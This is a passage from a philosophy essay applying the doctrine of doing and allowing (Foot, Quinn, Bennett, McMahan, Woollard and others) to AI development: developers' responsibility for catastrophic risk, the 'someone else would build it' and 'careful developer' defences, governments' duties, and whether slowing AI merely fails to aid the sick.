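However, the duty not to help a killer is usually less strict than the duty not to kill. Shops may sell kitchen knives, even though a few buyers will stab someone. Much depends on what the seller could foresee and how easily it could have taken precautions. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, warns that AI-driven terrorism could kill millions, and he is encouraged that some companies have said they will bear meaningful commercial costs to stop their models from contributing to it. A company that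 foresaw the danger and skipped the precautions to save money would look more like the chemist than the knife shop. Premise 2 is therefore easier to defend for someone who fears that AI systems will escape control than for someone who mainly fears their users.

### The plea that someone else would build it anyway

In the same January 2026 essay, Amodei writes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He is explaining why he thinks stopping the technology is untenable, but a developer could also use the point to deny responsibility, on the grounds that a company may not be imposing a danger that would exist without it.

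This reasoning relies on a simple test, that a person does harm only if the harm would not have happened without him. Frances Howard-Snyder refutes it with the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way and at the same time. By the simple test, Franz merely allows the death, but he plainly kills the prisoner. Howard-Snyder adds that having Hans in reserve "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

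The test can also wrongly count letting someone die as killing them. Kagan imagines a king who refuses to feed his starving younger brother. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well. The brother starves only because the king exists, but the king still only lets him die.

Howard-Snyder's case of the assassin Sassan raises the same problem for Bennett's test of possible movements. Sassan shoots Victor while Baxter waits to do it if Sassan hesitates. Bennett replied that Sassan does affect when Victor dies, since Baxter would have needed a moment longer. Howard-Snyder then changed the case so that Baxter would have killed Victor at exactly the same time. An AI developer can't appeal to this version, because its rivals would take slightly longer to build the technology. Even Bennett could therefore say that the developer helped to make a catastrophe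 happen on the day it did.

The same reasoning applies to risk as to killing. A developer can impose a risk even if a rival would have created the same danger and nobody's chance of being harmed has gone up. Suppose Sassan and Baxter each have a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers. Sassan spins the cylinder, fires at Victor and hears a click. If he had refused, Baxter would have done the same. Victor's chance of dying was one in six either way, yet it would be absurd to say that nobody had put him at risk, or that only Baxter had. We should measure the risk Sassan imposes by what his own shot might do, not by comparing it with the shot Baxter would have fired.

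AI companies aren't perfect substitutes for one another. If Sassan fires, Baxter doesn't act, but a company's rivals keep building whether or not it does, so each adds its own chance of disaster. Each company also adds to the competitive pressure that *Pacing the Frontier* describes, which makes it harder for the rest to slow down. If "someone else would do it" excused each company, none of them would be responsible for the danger.

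Replaceability does affect how much good a company can do by stopping, which is nearly all a consequentialist will care about. If its rivals would finish the same work a month later, stopping delays the work by about a month. For someone who accepts premise 1, replaceability is a reason to look for other ways to reduce the danger, but it doesn't justify contributing to it.

### The plea of the careful developer

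A developer has a better defence if it makes the race safer by taking part. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, posting on LessWrong as So8res, describes this as the usual excuse of AI companies' leaders, who think they can't stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He wants democracies to deny autocracies the chips they need, to give themselves a "buffer" of a few years to build AI more carefully while staying ahead.

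Unlike the appeal to replaceability, this defence is based on a benefit to the people at risk. Suppose Baxter's revolver has bullets in three of its six chambers and Sassan's has a bullet in only one. If Sassan fires first, Baxter will go home. Victor would prefer Sassan to fire, because that would lower his chance of dying from one in two to one in six.

Kamm's principle that we may not kill one person to prevent five murders doesn't clearly rule this out. In her case, the person killed is not one of the five saved, whereas Victor is safer if Sassan fires. Similarly, an extinction caused by AI would kill everybody whichever company caused it, so a developer that really reduced the total risk would reduce it for each person. If, as Unruh holds, the doctrine applies only when an action raises somebody's risk, it would give such a developer no special reason to stop.

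Whether a careful newcomer lowers the total risk depends largely on whether it displaces a more dangerous competitor. Suppose four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one is 18.5%. If a fifth company with a 1% chance joins them, the total rises to 19.4%. If it drives one of the four out of the race, the total falls to 15.1%. The newcomer can also lower the risk by giving its rivals better safety methods, or raise it by making them hurry. A company therefore can't justify joining the race merely by being safer than its competitors.

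On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which attacks this defence. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It calls Anthropic's conduct a reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton and Niko Kolodny.

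Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the more detailed charges that the Center published alongside the statement. The Center accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, of dropping in February its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. If true, these charges matter to the company's defence, though they don't prove that the world would be safer without Anthropic. A developer that promotes the most dangerous part of the race to investors gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and one that lobbies against safety laws makes it harder to restrain the rivals it says it is worried about.

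Twelve days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model, which counts in the company's favour. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay is a real sacrifice, but it also shows how little time a careful leader can give up without losing its lead.

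The developer also has to convince people outside the company that it is careful enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar objection to Amodei's January essay. He thinks that if years of building AI have given Amodei good reason to discount the gloomier predictions, Amodei owes the public that reasoning in detail. This seems fair, because while Sassan can show Victor his revolver, when a company asks people to accept a risk because the alternative is worse, usually only the company has examined both its system and its reasons for trusting it.

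Soares doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than others would, but he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything they can to change the circumstances. Sassan, in Howard-Snyder's original story, also knows that he could change his circumstances by turning his gun on Baxter, but he quickly suppresses the idea. A company has more peaceful options, such as supporting laws that would bind its rivals as well as itself. If it has such an option and doesn't use it, it can't excuse the risk it imposes by saying it had no better choice.

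### What a government owes the people it governs

A government that lets companies race doesn't obviously impose any risk itself. It is more like the dinner guest with the adrenaline injector, who could prevent a harm someone else is causing. Its duty to intervene is therefore a positive duty, like its duty to provide medical care. Premise 1 doesn't rank one positive duty above another, so the priority argument loses much of its force when addressed to governments.

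The distinction between negative and positive duties might favour allowing the race, because a ban interferes with developers, whereas a government that permits their work only fails to protect everyone else. If interference is harder to justify than a failure to protect, the burden of argument falls on those who support a ban.

One reply is that governments usually contribute to the danger themselves. A state does so if it pays for the fastest developers' computers or orders a safety agency to leave those developers alone, and premise 2 then applies to it too. But this reply covers only what a state has done, and some governments have done very little.

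A second reply is that even a passive government has a special duty to protect its citizens, because most states forbid them to stop a dangerous laboratory by force. Someone who takes away his neighbours' weapons and promises to guard them owes them more during a raid than a passing stranger would. This makes protection much more than charity, though failing to protect people is still not the same as killing them. It also doesn't settle how protection compares with health care, which many states have also promised.

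Human rights law gives the duty to protect a firmer basis. The right to life requires states to refrain from killing and to take positive steps against threats to life. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that this obliges them to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It relies on the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when the harm could be serious and irreversible. It would follow that a government can't wait for experts to agree on the probability of disaster.

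The argument that international law obliges governments to protect people against AI depends on treating the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, and its proponents acknowledge that the principle's exact legal scope is disputed. Even if they are right, this is a positive obligation, and patients can appeal to the right to life too. Extinction warrants more precaution than any single disease because nobody could recover from it, but that reason rests on how much is at stake, not on negative duties coming first.

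The argument that others would carry on is also stronger when a government makes it. Franz can't excuse torturing a prisoner by saying that Hans would do it otherwise, because his duty is not to torture. A government's duty to protect people requires only measures that would help protect them, and stopping domestic companies might achieve nothing if foreign ones would create the same danger just as quickly. Amodei expects authoritarian countries to keep going even if every democracy stops. If he is right, a government still has to look for something that would work, such as an international agreement, or rules that make domestic companies safer without giving up their lead. Mowshowitz finds several principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay, including outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

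### Systems that are already in use

So far the question has been whether to build a system. A company may also discover that a system it has already released is dangerous. Because the release is in the past, the company can now only intervene or fail to intervene, which might suggest that its only remaining duty is a positive one.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Nathan Hanna have studied cases of this kind. In one, a woman put a lethal dose of poison in a teapot this morning, and her victim will drink from it this afternoon unless she warns him. Hanna points out that if she doesn't warn him, she fails to stop her earlier act from becoming a killing, but that failure is not itself a killing.

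Hanna argues that letting oneself become a killer is worse than ordinary letting die, but not as bad as killing. If the poisoner can either warn her victim or save five strangers from drowning, she must warn her victim, although normally we should save the larger number. Now suppose five people are about to drink the tea she poisoned, and she can reach them in time only by driving over an unconscious man on a narrow road. If letting herself become the killer of five were as bad as killing five people now, she ought to run him over, since killing one is better than killing five, but Hanna thinks she may not run him over.

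Persson doubts that anyone can justify such an intermediate duty. To explain why the woman must warn her own victim first, he thinks we have to say that she should care more about the deaths she causes than about other deaths, which strikes him as repulsively self-indulgent. To explain why she may not drive over the man, we have to say that what she does now matters more than what she did this morning, which he finds mysterious. His first complaint seems to miss that she owes the warning to the man who is about to drink her poison. He can demand it from her in a way that he couldn't demand it from a passer-by, so she needn't be thinking about her own moral record when she puts him first.

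If Hanna is right, a company that learns its system may kill people can't treat shutting it down as one good cause among many. Suppose it has a single team of engineers, who could either disable the system or finish a medical project that would save somewhat more lives. The company should disable the system first, for the same reason the poisoner should give her warning before she rescues the swimmers. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause on new releases. Such a pause would not meet this duty, because it leaves older systems running.

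But the duty does not permit the company to cut the power to a hospital to stop its system, even if this would save more people than it killed, unless the numbers were large enough to justify killing in general. The company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it has published the weights, it may be unable to stop the system because other people can keep copies and go on using them. The poisoner can still warn her victim, but the company may have no warning to give that would make anyone safe.

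## Removing protection and stopping a rescuer

Someone who didn't create a danger can still contribute to a death by taking away something that would have saved the victim, or by stopping somebody who was coming to help. It isn't obvious whether this counts as doing harm or allowing it, but under the doctrine of doing and allowing, the answer affects how strong a justification the person needs.

Jeff McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, discusses a woman who jumps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a self-standing net below her, but while he is busy with other work, her enemy pulls the net away and she dies. In a second version, the firefighter himself moves the net to another building to catch two other people, and she dies. McMahan thinks that the enemy kills her but the firefighter merely lets her die, although both remove the net.

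The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this case with three others. In the first, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more people arrive who need it to survive, so she unplugs him to save them. In the second, Bennett telephones to cancel his donation to the poor village. In the third, a man pulls the lever of a gallows, opening the trapdoor under an innocent person with a noose around his neck. The doctor and Bennett both seem to allow harm, but the man at the gallows clearly kills his victim, even though the lever only removes the floor.

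Many guns work like the gallows. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that pulling a trigger often fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. If removing a barrier never counted as doing harm, many people who shoot someone dead would count as merely letting their victim die.

### Counting every removal as doing harm

Quinn and Bennett would say that everyone in these stories does harm. Quinn's test requires an action, and pulling a lever, unplugging a machine and making a telephone call are all actions. Bennett's test requires that few of the other movements the person could have made would have led to the deaths, which is also true in each story.

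This gives the right result for the enemy and the hangman, but the cancelled donation is much harder. If Bennett does harm by cancelling it, but would only have allowed harm by never offering it, then starting to give to charity is risky. Joe Carlsmith notes in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* that people would have to be careful about setting up automatic donations, because cancelling them would be more serious than starting them. They would also have to be careful about commenting on grant applications that would have succeeded without their input.

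Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, defend the classification by denying that it matters morally. They say you let something happen only if it would have happened even if you had made no decision. The doctor's first patient would have lived if she had fainted before reaching the plug, so she causes his death. But they think it absurd to forbid her to withdraw help she was free not to give in the first place.

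Persson and Savulescu also argue that a doctor who switches off a patient's respirator is not merely letting him die. If she leaves it running, she lets him live. If switching it off were only letting him die, she would be letting something happen whatever she did. They think at least one of her options must make a difference to what happens.

Persson and Savulescu apply this to Tony Bland, who was in a persistent vegetative state when Britain's Law Lords authorised doctors to remove his feeding tube. The judges regarded this as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu reply that removing the tube caused his death, whereas not replacing an empty food bag would have let him die. They suspect that calling the removal "letting die" allowed the judges to avoid explaining how it differed from killing a patient for his own good, which the law forbade.

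If killing is no harder to justify than letting die, calling the doctor's act a killing creates no problem. But Quinn wanted his distinction to explain why killing needs a stronger justification, so he can't use this defence. He would have to give withdrawals of aid the special treatment that he mentioned but never worked out.

### Counting every removal as allowing harm

Foot counted enabling as a way of allowing harm. In *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm* (2011), Samuel Rickless similarly argues that enabling harm is morally equivalent to allowing it. He defines enabling harm as removing an obstacle that would have kept an existing causal sequence from leading to a foreseen harm. This view fits the cases of the doctor and the firefighter, but the enemy and the hangman seem to be killers.

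Rickless answers that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. He thinks that a passer-by with no grudge who moved the net to save more people would merely allow the woman's death, as the firefighter does. The enemy is a much worse person, but someone can behave appallingly and still only let another person die, as Rachels's Jones did.

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard describes two cases without malice. A private citizen needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped at the top of another burning building. In one case he takes back his own net from under the falling person, and in the other he takes a net that belongs to that person. Woollard thinks he may take the first net but not the second. The man's motive and the result are the same in both cases, so malice can't explain the difference.

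Rickless treats the gallows separately. He argues that nothing was threatening the condemned man until the lever moved, so the hangman starts a fatal sequence and does harm in the ordinary way. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with his view that Quinn's neighbour was already in danger before anyone neglected the furnace. A man standing on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck seems to be in at least as much danger.

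People also make plans that depend on a protection staying in place. Suppose the woman on the roof could have waited for a ladder, but jumps because she can see the net. Someone who then removes the net seems to owe her a better justification than someone who never put one there. Lippert-Rasmussen (2015), in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, uses cases of reasonable reliance and self-defence to argue that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it. He includes people who reasonably believe that a protection will be put in place, as well as those who can already see one.

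### McMahan's three questions

McMahan thinks removing a protection counts as allowing harm, rather than doing it, if the person who removes it also provided it and it either needs further contributions from him or has not yet begun to operate. He classifies all other removals as doing harm.

The enemy did not provide the net, so he does harm. The firefighter did provide it, and although it stands up by itself, it had not yet caught the woman when he moved it, so he allows her death. If he had dragged it from under her after it caught her, and she had fallen to the pavement, he would have killed her. Bennett's donation had not yet reached the village. The respirator was already operating, but it needed the hospital's continuing support. On McMahan's account, one person can also act for another, so it makes no difference if a second firefighter from the same crew moves the net.

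Persson and Savulescu point out a complication in his second question. A machine can run without anyone touching it and still not count as self-sustaining, because it uses resources that properly belong to the provider. They think this undermines McMahan's aim of separating killing from letting die without relying on moral judgements. McMahan warns that people say a mother who starves her baby has killed it only because they disapprove of her. Persson and Savulescu accuse him of the opposite mistake of calling some withdrawals letting die because he thinks they are permissible.

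Taking away your own property can be terribly wrong when it is protecting someone. Woollard imagines a man who pulls his own net from under a falling person to save its expensive frame from a fire. McMahan's test implies that he lets the person die rather than kills them, but few people would say he was permitted to do it, and many would call it murder. Woollard's explanation is that it matters whether someone acted, not only whether he did harm, so taking back a net is worse than never putting it out.

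The gallows is a harder case for McMahan. If the hangman owns the trapdoor, he is providing the floor from his own resources, so under the test he may count as letting the man die. McMahan's 1993 description of letting die excluded anyone causally responsible for the victim's need, which would rule out a hangman who had tied the noose. But McMahan later decided that this condition wasn't necessary. If someone infects a man with a deadly disease, keeps him alive by connecting their bodies and then disconnects them, McMahan's later view is that he killed the man by infecting him but merely let him die by disconnecting him.

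By that reasoning, the hangman would kill his victim by tying the noose and merely let him die by pulling the lever, which is absurd. McMahan could instead use Rickless's reply that a floor isn't aid to someone who isn't yet under threat.

Woollard also distinguishes between removals, but relies more on who has a claim to the protection. As Blair explains, removing it is part of the harmful sequence if the victim owns it, if its owner has legitimately made it available to protect him, or if he has some other claim to it besides needing it. In *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, Woollard (2019) gives a variant of her story about Bob's snakebite in which a car stands between Victor and the rolling boulder, and Bob can survive only by driving it to hospital. She thinks Bob may take the car if it is his own but not if it is Victor's, even though Victor needs it equally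 in both cases.

Blair tests this account with a case in which a man pushes an occupied car down a slope towards a cliff. The rolling car sets off a landslide, which washes away a rock that would have stopped the car before it reached the cliff. The man obviously kills the driver, but the driver had no claim to the rock, so its absence seems to break the sequence between the push and the death. Woollard replies that the death also depends on the push in another way, because the push would have killed the driver even if someone else had removed the rock.

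Blair still objects that a stabbing kills by cutting off the flow of blood to the brain, and if the blood had stopped for some other reason, the death wouldn't have depended on the knife. Woollard could answer that the blood belongs to the victim, so an attacker who stops it is removing the victim's own protection. That seems right, and it shows how heavily her account relies on ownership.

McMahan himself was unsure how much these distinctions could matter. At the end of his 1993 article, he wonders whether the way someone acts on a single occasion could be more important than an entire human life, since one more person dies if the agent lets two people die rather than killing one.

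### Proposals for a third category

Other philosophers conclude that removing a protection is neither ordinary doing nor ordinary allowing. Matthew Hanser puts it in a category he calls preventing people from being saved. In his view it infringes the victim's right against interference, as killing does, but is otherwise no harder to justify than letting someone die. He makes an exception where the person who takes what the victim needs doesn't own it. So Bennett's call to his accountant is no worse than not donating, but the enemy can't use this defence because the net isn't his.

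If Hanser is right, we can't explain why killing is worse than letting die just by saying that negative duties are stronger than positive ones. Someone who prevents a rescue can breach a negative duty without doing anything harder to justify than failing to help.

In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland accept part of this. They think that if an obstacle is about to stop a car carrying one person from going over a cliff, you may take it to stop another car carrying two, although you may not kill one person to save two. But they deny that enabling harm is always as easy to justify as allowing it, and they support this with three ways you could save one of your limbs from a rolling cart.

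In the first case, you put a rock in front of your limb, so you can't use the rock to save Sue, who is in the path of another cart. This seems permissible. In the second, the only place you can put the rock is on top of someone sitting in a ditch, and it will crush their skull. Putting it there is clearly wrong. In the third, the rock is already in position to save Sue, and you take it away to protect yourself. Barry and Øverland think this is plainly impermissible too, though perhaps not as wrong as crushing someone.

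Nothing in the first story suggests that the rock was yours, so Hanser can't easily distinguish the two cases by saying that you had no right to the rock protecting Sue. He would do better to question the verdict, as Woollard does. She doesn't find it obvious that you must lose a limb rather than move the rock, and anyone who agrees with her will find Barry and Øverland's argument less persuasive.

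Timothy Hall calls his third category denials of resources. He argues that how serious it is to deny someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it, whereas a person can know that stabbing someone is wrong without knowing anything about property. Hall also thinks that the rules about resources, unlike those about stabbing people or failing to rescue them, do not rest on rights that people would have without any political institutions.

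This explains the respirator case well, since hospitals need a policy on who may use one. It works less well when nobody owns the protection, as when a boulder on an open hillside stands between a rolling car and a cliff. Hall could reply that a society needs rules for using such things too. But someone who rolls the boulder away for fun behaves badly whether or not there are any rules.

Barry and Øverland define their third category, enabling harm, by what physically happens. If someone does harm, something he did is relevant to it and a complete causal process connects the two. If he allows harm, neither condition holds. He enables harm if something he did is relevant but no complete causal process connects it to the harm. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it.

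Barry and Øverland make a fine distinction between two cases of removing a rock. If the rock is holding a cart still at the top of a hill and Sue removes it, she releases the cart's stored energy and does harm to the man below. If the cart is already rolling towards the rock when she removes the rock, she only enables harm. The gallows lever resembles the rock that holds the cart still, so they can count the hangman as a killer.

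Woollard's example of Victor's car is much harder for Barry and Øverland, because the physical events are the same whoever owns the car. But they accept that some ways of enabling harm are much more serious than others. Handing a loaded gun to a likely murderer is very hard to justify, even to save your own life, while ducking a bullet that then hits the person behind you is easy to justify. They could say that ownership also affects how serious it is to enable harm, but doesn't turn enabling harm into doing harm. Woollard suspects that the remaining disagreement is partly about how to use the word "allow".

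### Experiments on how people classify enabling

Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Øverland (2014) tested whether ordinary people recognise a third category in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*. They recruited three separate groups of 240 Americans online. Each person read one of eight short stories in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man called Tom, so 30 people in each group read each story.

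John either pushes the cart, fails to put a rock in its way, removes a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping. In half the stories, John knows what will happen to Tom and could easily behave differently, while in the other half he has no way of knowing. The first group of participants had to describe John's behaviour as doing harm or allowing harm, and the second could also choose enabling harm. The third rated how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom, from 1 to 7.

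| What John does | Does he know? | "Allowing", from two options | "Enabling", from three options | Should compensate Tom (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | Yes | 17% | 13% | 6.2 |
| Pushes the cart | No | 43% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Doesn't put a rock in its way | Yes | 90% | 20% | 4.3 |
| Doesn't put a rock in its way | No | 93% | 17% | 2.6 |
| Removes the rock | Yes | 37% | 37% | 5.9 |
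| Removes the rock | No | 80% | 63% | 2.5 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | Yes | 40% | 53% | 6.0 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | No | 60% | 77% | 2.6 |

When people had only two descriptions to choose from, they disagreed much more about removing the rock and blocking Tom's escape than about failing to stop the cart. When they had three, they most often described both removing the rock and blocking the escape as "enabling". Barry and colleagues conclude that philosophers should stop trying to fit every case into two categories.

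The results support that conclusion less firmly than they seem to. When John knowingly removed the rock, 11 people called it enabling, 10 called it doing and 9 called it allowing. That split looks more like confusion than a shared third category. Just over half of those who read about John unknowingly pushing the cart also called that enabling, although philosophers agree that he does harm. Perhaps people chose "enabling" because it sounded less like an accusation.

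The compensation ratings for enabling depended on whether John knew what he was doing. If he knew, people thought he owed Tom about as much for removing the rock or blocking his escape as for pushing the cart. If he didn't know, they thought he owed no more than if he had failed to stop the cart. So these ratings don't put enabling halfway between doing and allowing either, and a person who knowingly stops someone from reaching safety can't expect others to treat him as a bystander. But the experiment covered only compensation after an injury, not whether John could have justified his behaviour by saving more people.

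### Protections that do not exist yet

Most of the cases so far involve an existing protection. Rickless's definition of enabling harm requires someone to withdraw an obstacle, and McMahan asks about a net that someone has already provided. But people can also die because someone stopped a protection from being created.

Suppose the enemy grabs the firefighter while he is still carrying the net. This seems at least as bad as pulling the net away once it is in place, and it wrongs the firefighter as well as the woman. She doesn't own the net and it isn't yet protecting her, but its owner has decided to use it to save her. Suppose instead that a year earlier the enemy had persuaded the town not to buy any nets. In both cases the woman dies because there is no net to catch her, but it is much less clear in the second case that the enemy killed her.

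Barry and Øverland discuss a much larger case of this kind. In 2003 a *New York Times* editorial said that American cotton subsidies were killing farmers in Burkina Faso. Barry and Øverland reply that subsidies and tariffs can stop poor people from earning what they need to survive, but that doing so enables harm rather than kills. They imagine a tariff that would prevent 10,000 deaths in one poor country while raising deaths in another from 1,000 to 2,000. They think a government could be permitted to impose this tariff, but not to kill 1,000 people to save 10,000.

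The people in the second country would have survived by selling goods to willing buyers, so they lose a chance to save themselves, not just some help from the government that imposes the tariff. Still, preventing a possible rescue is not always like pulling away a net. A careers adviser who talks a student out of medicine may prevent hundreds of rescues, but she has not killed anyone. However, she only gave advice, which the student was free to ignore. A government that forbade him to study medicine would be harder to excuse.

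The same uncertainty affects decisions about AI. Officials who lock up a drug that an AI system has already designed take away something that exists and that some patients may be counting on. A government that bans the work that might have led to the drug stops people who want to provide a cure but don't have one yet and may never find one. It is unclear whether preventing a protection from ever existing is like removing one that already exists.

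## Whether slowing AI only fails to aid the sick

Premise 3 of the priority argument is that delaying AI only fails to aid the sick. A woman dying of a disease that AI might cure could object that she has a right to the cure, so a company that delays it owes her more than charity. She could also object that somebody is stopping the people who want to help her. A company that slows its own research stops nobody else, so she has a complaint against it only if it owed her help. But she may have a complaint against a government that bans the research, even if nobody owed her a cure.

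### What patients can claim

Most people accept a general duty of rescue, which requires us to save someone from serious danger when we can do so with little sacrifice. Under this duty, a person who finds an injured cyclist has to call an ambulance. Building advanced AI in the hope of curing cancer is not an easy rescue, because it costs billions of dollars, nobody knows whom it would save, and it may endanger other people.

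Some of the help AI companies could give would take much less effort. Suppose a company's present model has found a promising treatment for a rare disease, and a researcher could send the details to a hospital in an afternoon. She is then in much the same position as the person who finds the cyclist. Slowing the training of the company's next model wouldn't excuse her for withholding the details.

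Doctors and governments owe the sick more than strangers do. A doctor has taken on a patient who might otherwise have gone to someone else, so she can't leave him untreated on the grounds that she has already done enough good that day. But her duty is to use existing medicine, not to invent new drugs. A government that promises health care promises a fair share of existing treatments and perhaps some support for research. Its citizens could complain if it spent nothing on studying common diseases, but they couldn't demand that it allow a particular project regardless of how dangerous it is.

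It is hard to see how anyone could have a right to receive a cure that nobody has invented. Suppose a chemist had been close to discovering insulin in 1915 but had given up chemistry to paint. His decision would have been terrible for a child who died of diabetes in 1920, two years before doctors first saved a patient with insulin. But he wouldn't have owed her insulin, and neither would anyone else.

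If the chemist had carried on and a rival had burned down his laboratory, the child would still have had no right to be given insulin, but her parents could reasonably say that the rival had wronged both her and the chemist. Their complaint would be that the rival stopped someone from looking for a cure, not that he failed to supply one. Patients can make this complaint even about a cure that does not exist yet and might never have been found.

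A sick person's complaint against a ban is weaker if the research was unlikely to produce a cure. But people who worry about an AI catastrophe can't dismiss the complaint just because the cure is uncertain, since the catastrophe is uncertain too. If a 2% chance of killing someone counts against racing to build AI, then taking away someone's 2% chance of a cure must count for something against a ban.

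### Andreessen's charge of murder

Marc Andreessen made a much stronger accusation in a manifesto published on 16 October 2023. He claimed that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" (quoted in Jones, 2023, *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*). The manifesto is largely a list of beliefs ("We believe" occurs 113 times), so it is worth working out what would have to be true for this claim to be right.

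More people may well die if AI is slowed, but legislators who vote for a ban are not murderers in the ordinary sense. Murder is killing someone without an adequate justification, normally with the intention of killing or seriously injuring them. These legislators don't intend anyone to die of cancer, and they would welcome a cure found by other means. Their lack of intent doesn't settle whether they kill people, because a driver who skids into a pedestrian can kill her without wanting to.

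Showing that people die because AI was slowed doesn't settle whether those who slowed it killed them. In one sense, we cause whatever would not have happened if we had behaved differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, in this sense, someone who doesn't water a houseplant causes its death. Ben Bronner argued in 2018 that there is also a narrower sense, in which people cause harm only if they do it rather than allow it, and that medical rules against causing a patient's death use the word in that sense. It remains unclear how to define the narrower sense, but showing that people would have lived if AI had not been slowed establishes only that slowing it caused their deaths in the broader sense.

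Andreessen refers to AI that was "prevented from existing". That is a fair description of what a ban does, but it fits less well when a company decides not to build a model, because the company hasn't prevented anyone else from building it.

A reply in Fortune (2023) the next day asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI might end. The second question is fair. On the first, a ban on the most capable general-purpose models could delay treatments even if nobody wanted it to and the law exempted medical research. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because making them required other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. People who want faster AI expect general-purpose systems to speed up all the work that medicine depends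 on, including manufacturing and delivery. If they are right, exempting specialised medical tools from a ban would preserve only some of the benefit.

### The surgeon at gunpoint and the scientist who retires

People can think that delaying AI harms the sick without calling it murder. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster AI largely because he expects it to benefit billions of people alive today, including through medical progress. He would accept a delay that improved safety enough, but points out that making a whole society more cautious typically requires coercion.

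Two readers of Bostrom's paper argued in 2026 about whether slowing AI harms the sick or only fails to aid them. The reader who opposed a pause held that anyone who blocked a cure for cancer would harm the people who then died of it, even if he called their deaths a "foregone benefit".

The other reader, who supported regulation, replied that patients sue a factory whose emissions gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before she would have discovered their cure, or an agency that turned down her grant. The patients may be right to be angry with the agency, but on this view only the factory has harmed them.

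The opponent of a pause answered that a government harms the sick if it uses force to stop AI companies from speeding up medicine, just as a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient who dies as a result. But the opponent accepted that blocking progress by force is fundamentally different from choosing not to contribute to it, so the analogy is no objection to a company that slows its own work.

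The supporter of regulation agreed that the gunman harms the patient but denied that this was because he used force. A surgeon who gives up halfway through an operation also harms her patient, though nobody forced her to stop. Someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not the people her discoveries would have helped.

The reader who supported regulation conceded that a person who dies is harmed, but argued that the disease is responsible, not the regulators. The reader who opposed a pause conceded that nobody could sue policymakers for delaying cures, but did not see why that mattered. This reader also conceded that the case for speeding up depends largely on the risks being low, which is important because it is much easier to condemn the gunman if the operation endangers only the patient.

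Lawsuits are a poor test of who has harmed whom. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue the people who built it, but they would clearly have done harm. The case of the forced retirement is also less clear than it looks. Suppose a drug company kidnaps a chemist the night before she can publish the formula for a cheap cure, so that it can keep selling its own treatment. The patients who die waiting seem to be the company's victims too. They would not seem to be victims of a university that had made her retire ten years earlier under a general rule. The company acts to block a cure that is nearly ready, whereas the university doesn't know there will be one. Legislators who ban AI work fall in between, since they know they may be delaying cures but don't want to, and most of the cures are probably years away.

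The surgeon who gives up halfway has taken on her patient and cut him open. Experiments by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues in 2020 suggest that people's views about what someone ought to do affect whether they see end-of-life conduct as doing or allowing harm. So the surgeon's clear duty to her patient to finish may be part of why we are inclined to say she kills him. An AI company that halts a drug trial while patients are taking the drug is more like her than like the scientist who retires.

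The supporter of regulation also objected to the word "harm" because harmful policies need a stronger justification than policies that merely fail to prevent harm, which puts an extra burden on anyone who favours regulation. Using the word also treats rapid AI progress as the default. Kamm has suggested that we decide what the default is by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the agent had not intervened, except where something else would have caused the same harm. For a government considering a ban, the default is then whatever the companies would do if it left them alone, however reckless that may be. Colombo objected in 2018 that this works only for someone who already accepts a particular account of doing and allowing. That may be true, but people on both sides could at least apply Kamm's standard without first agreeing about how fast AI ought to develop.

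### How the accounts classify each kind of delay

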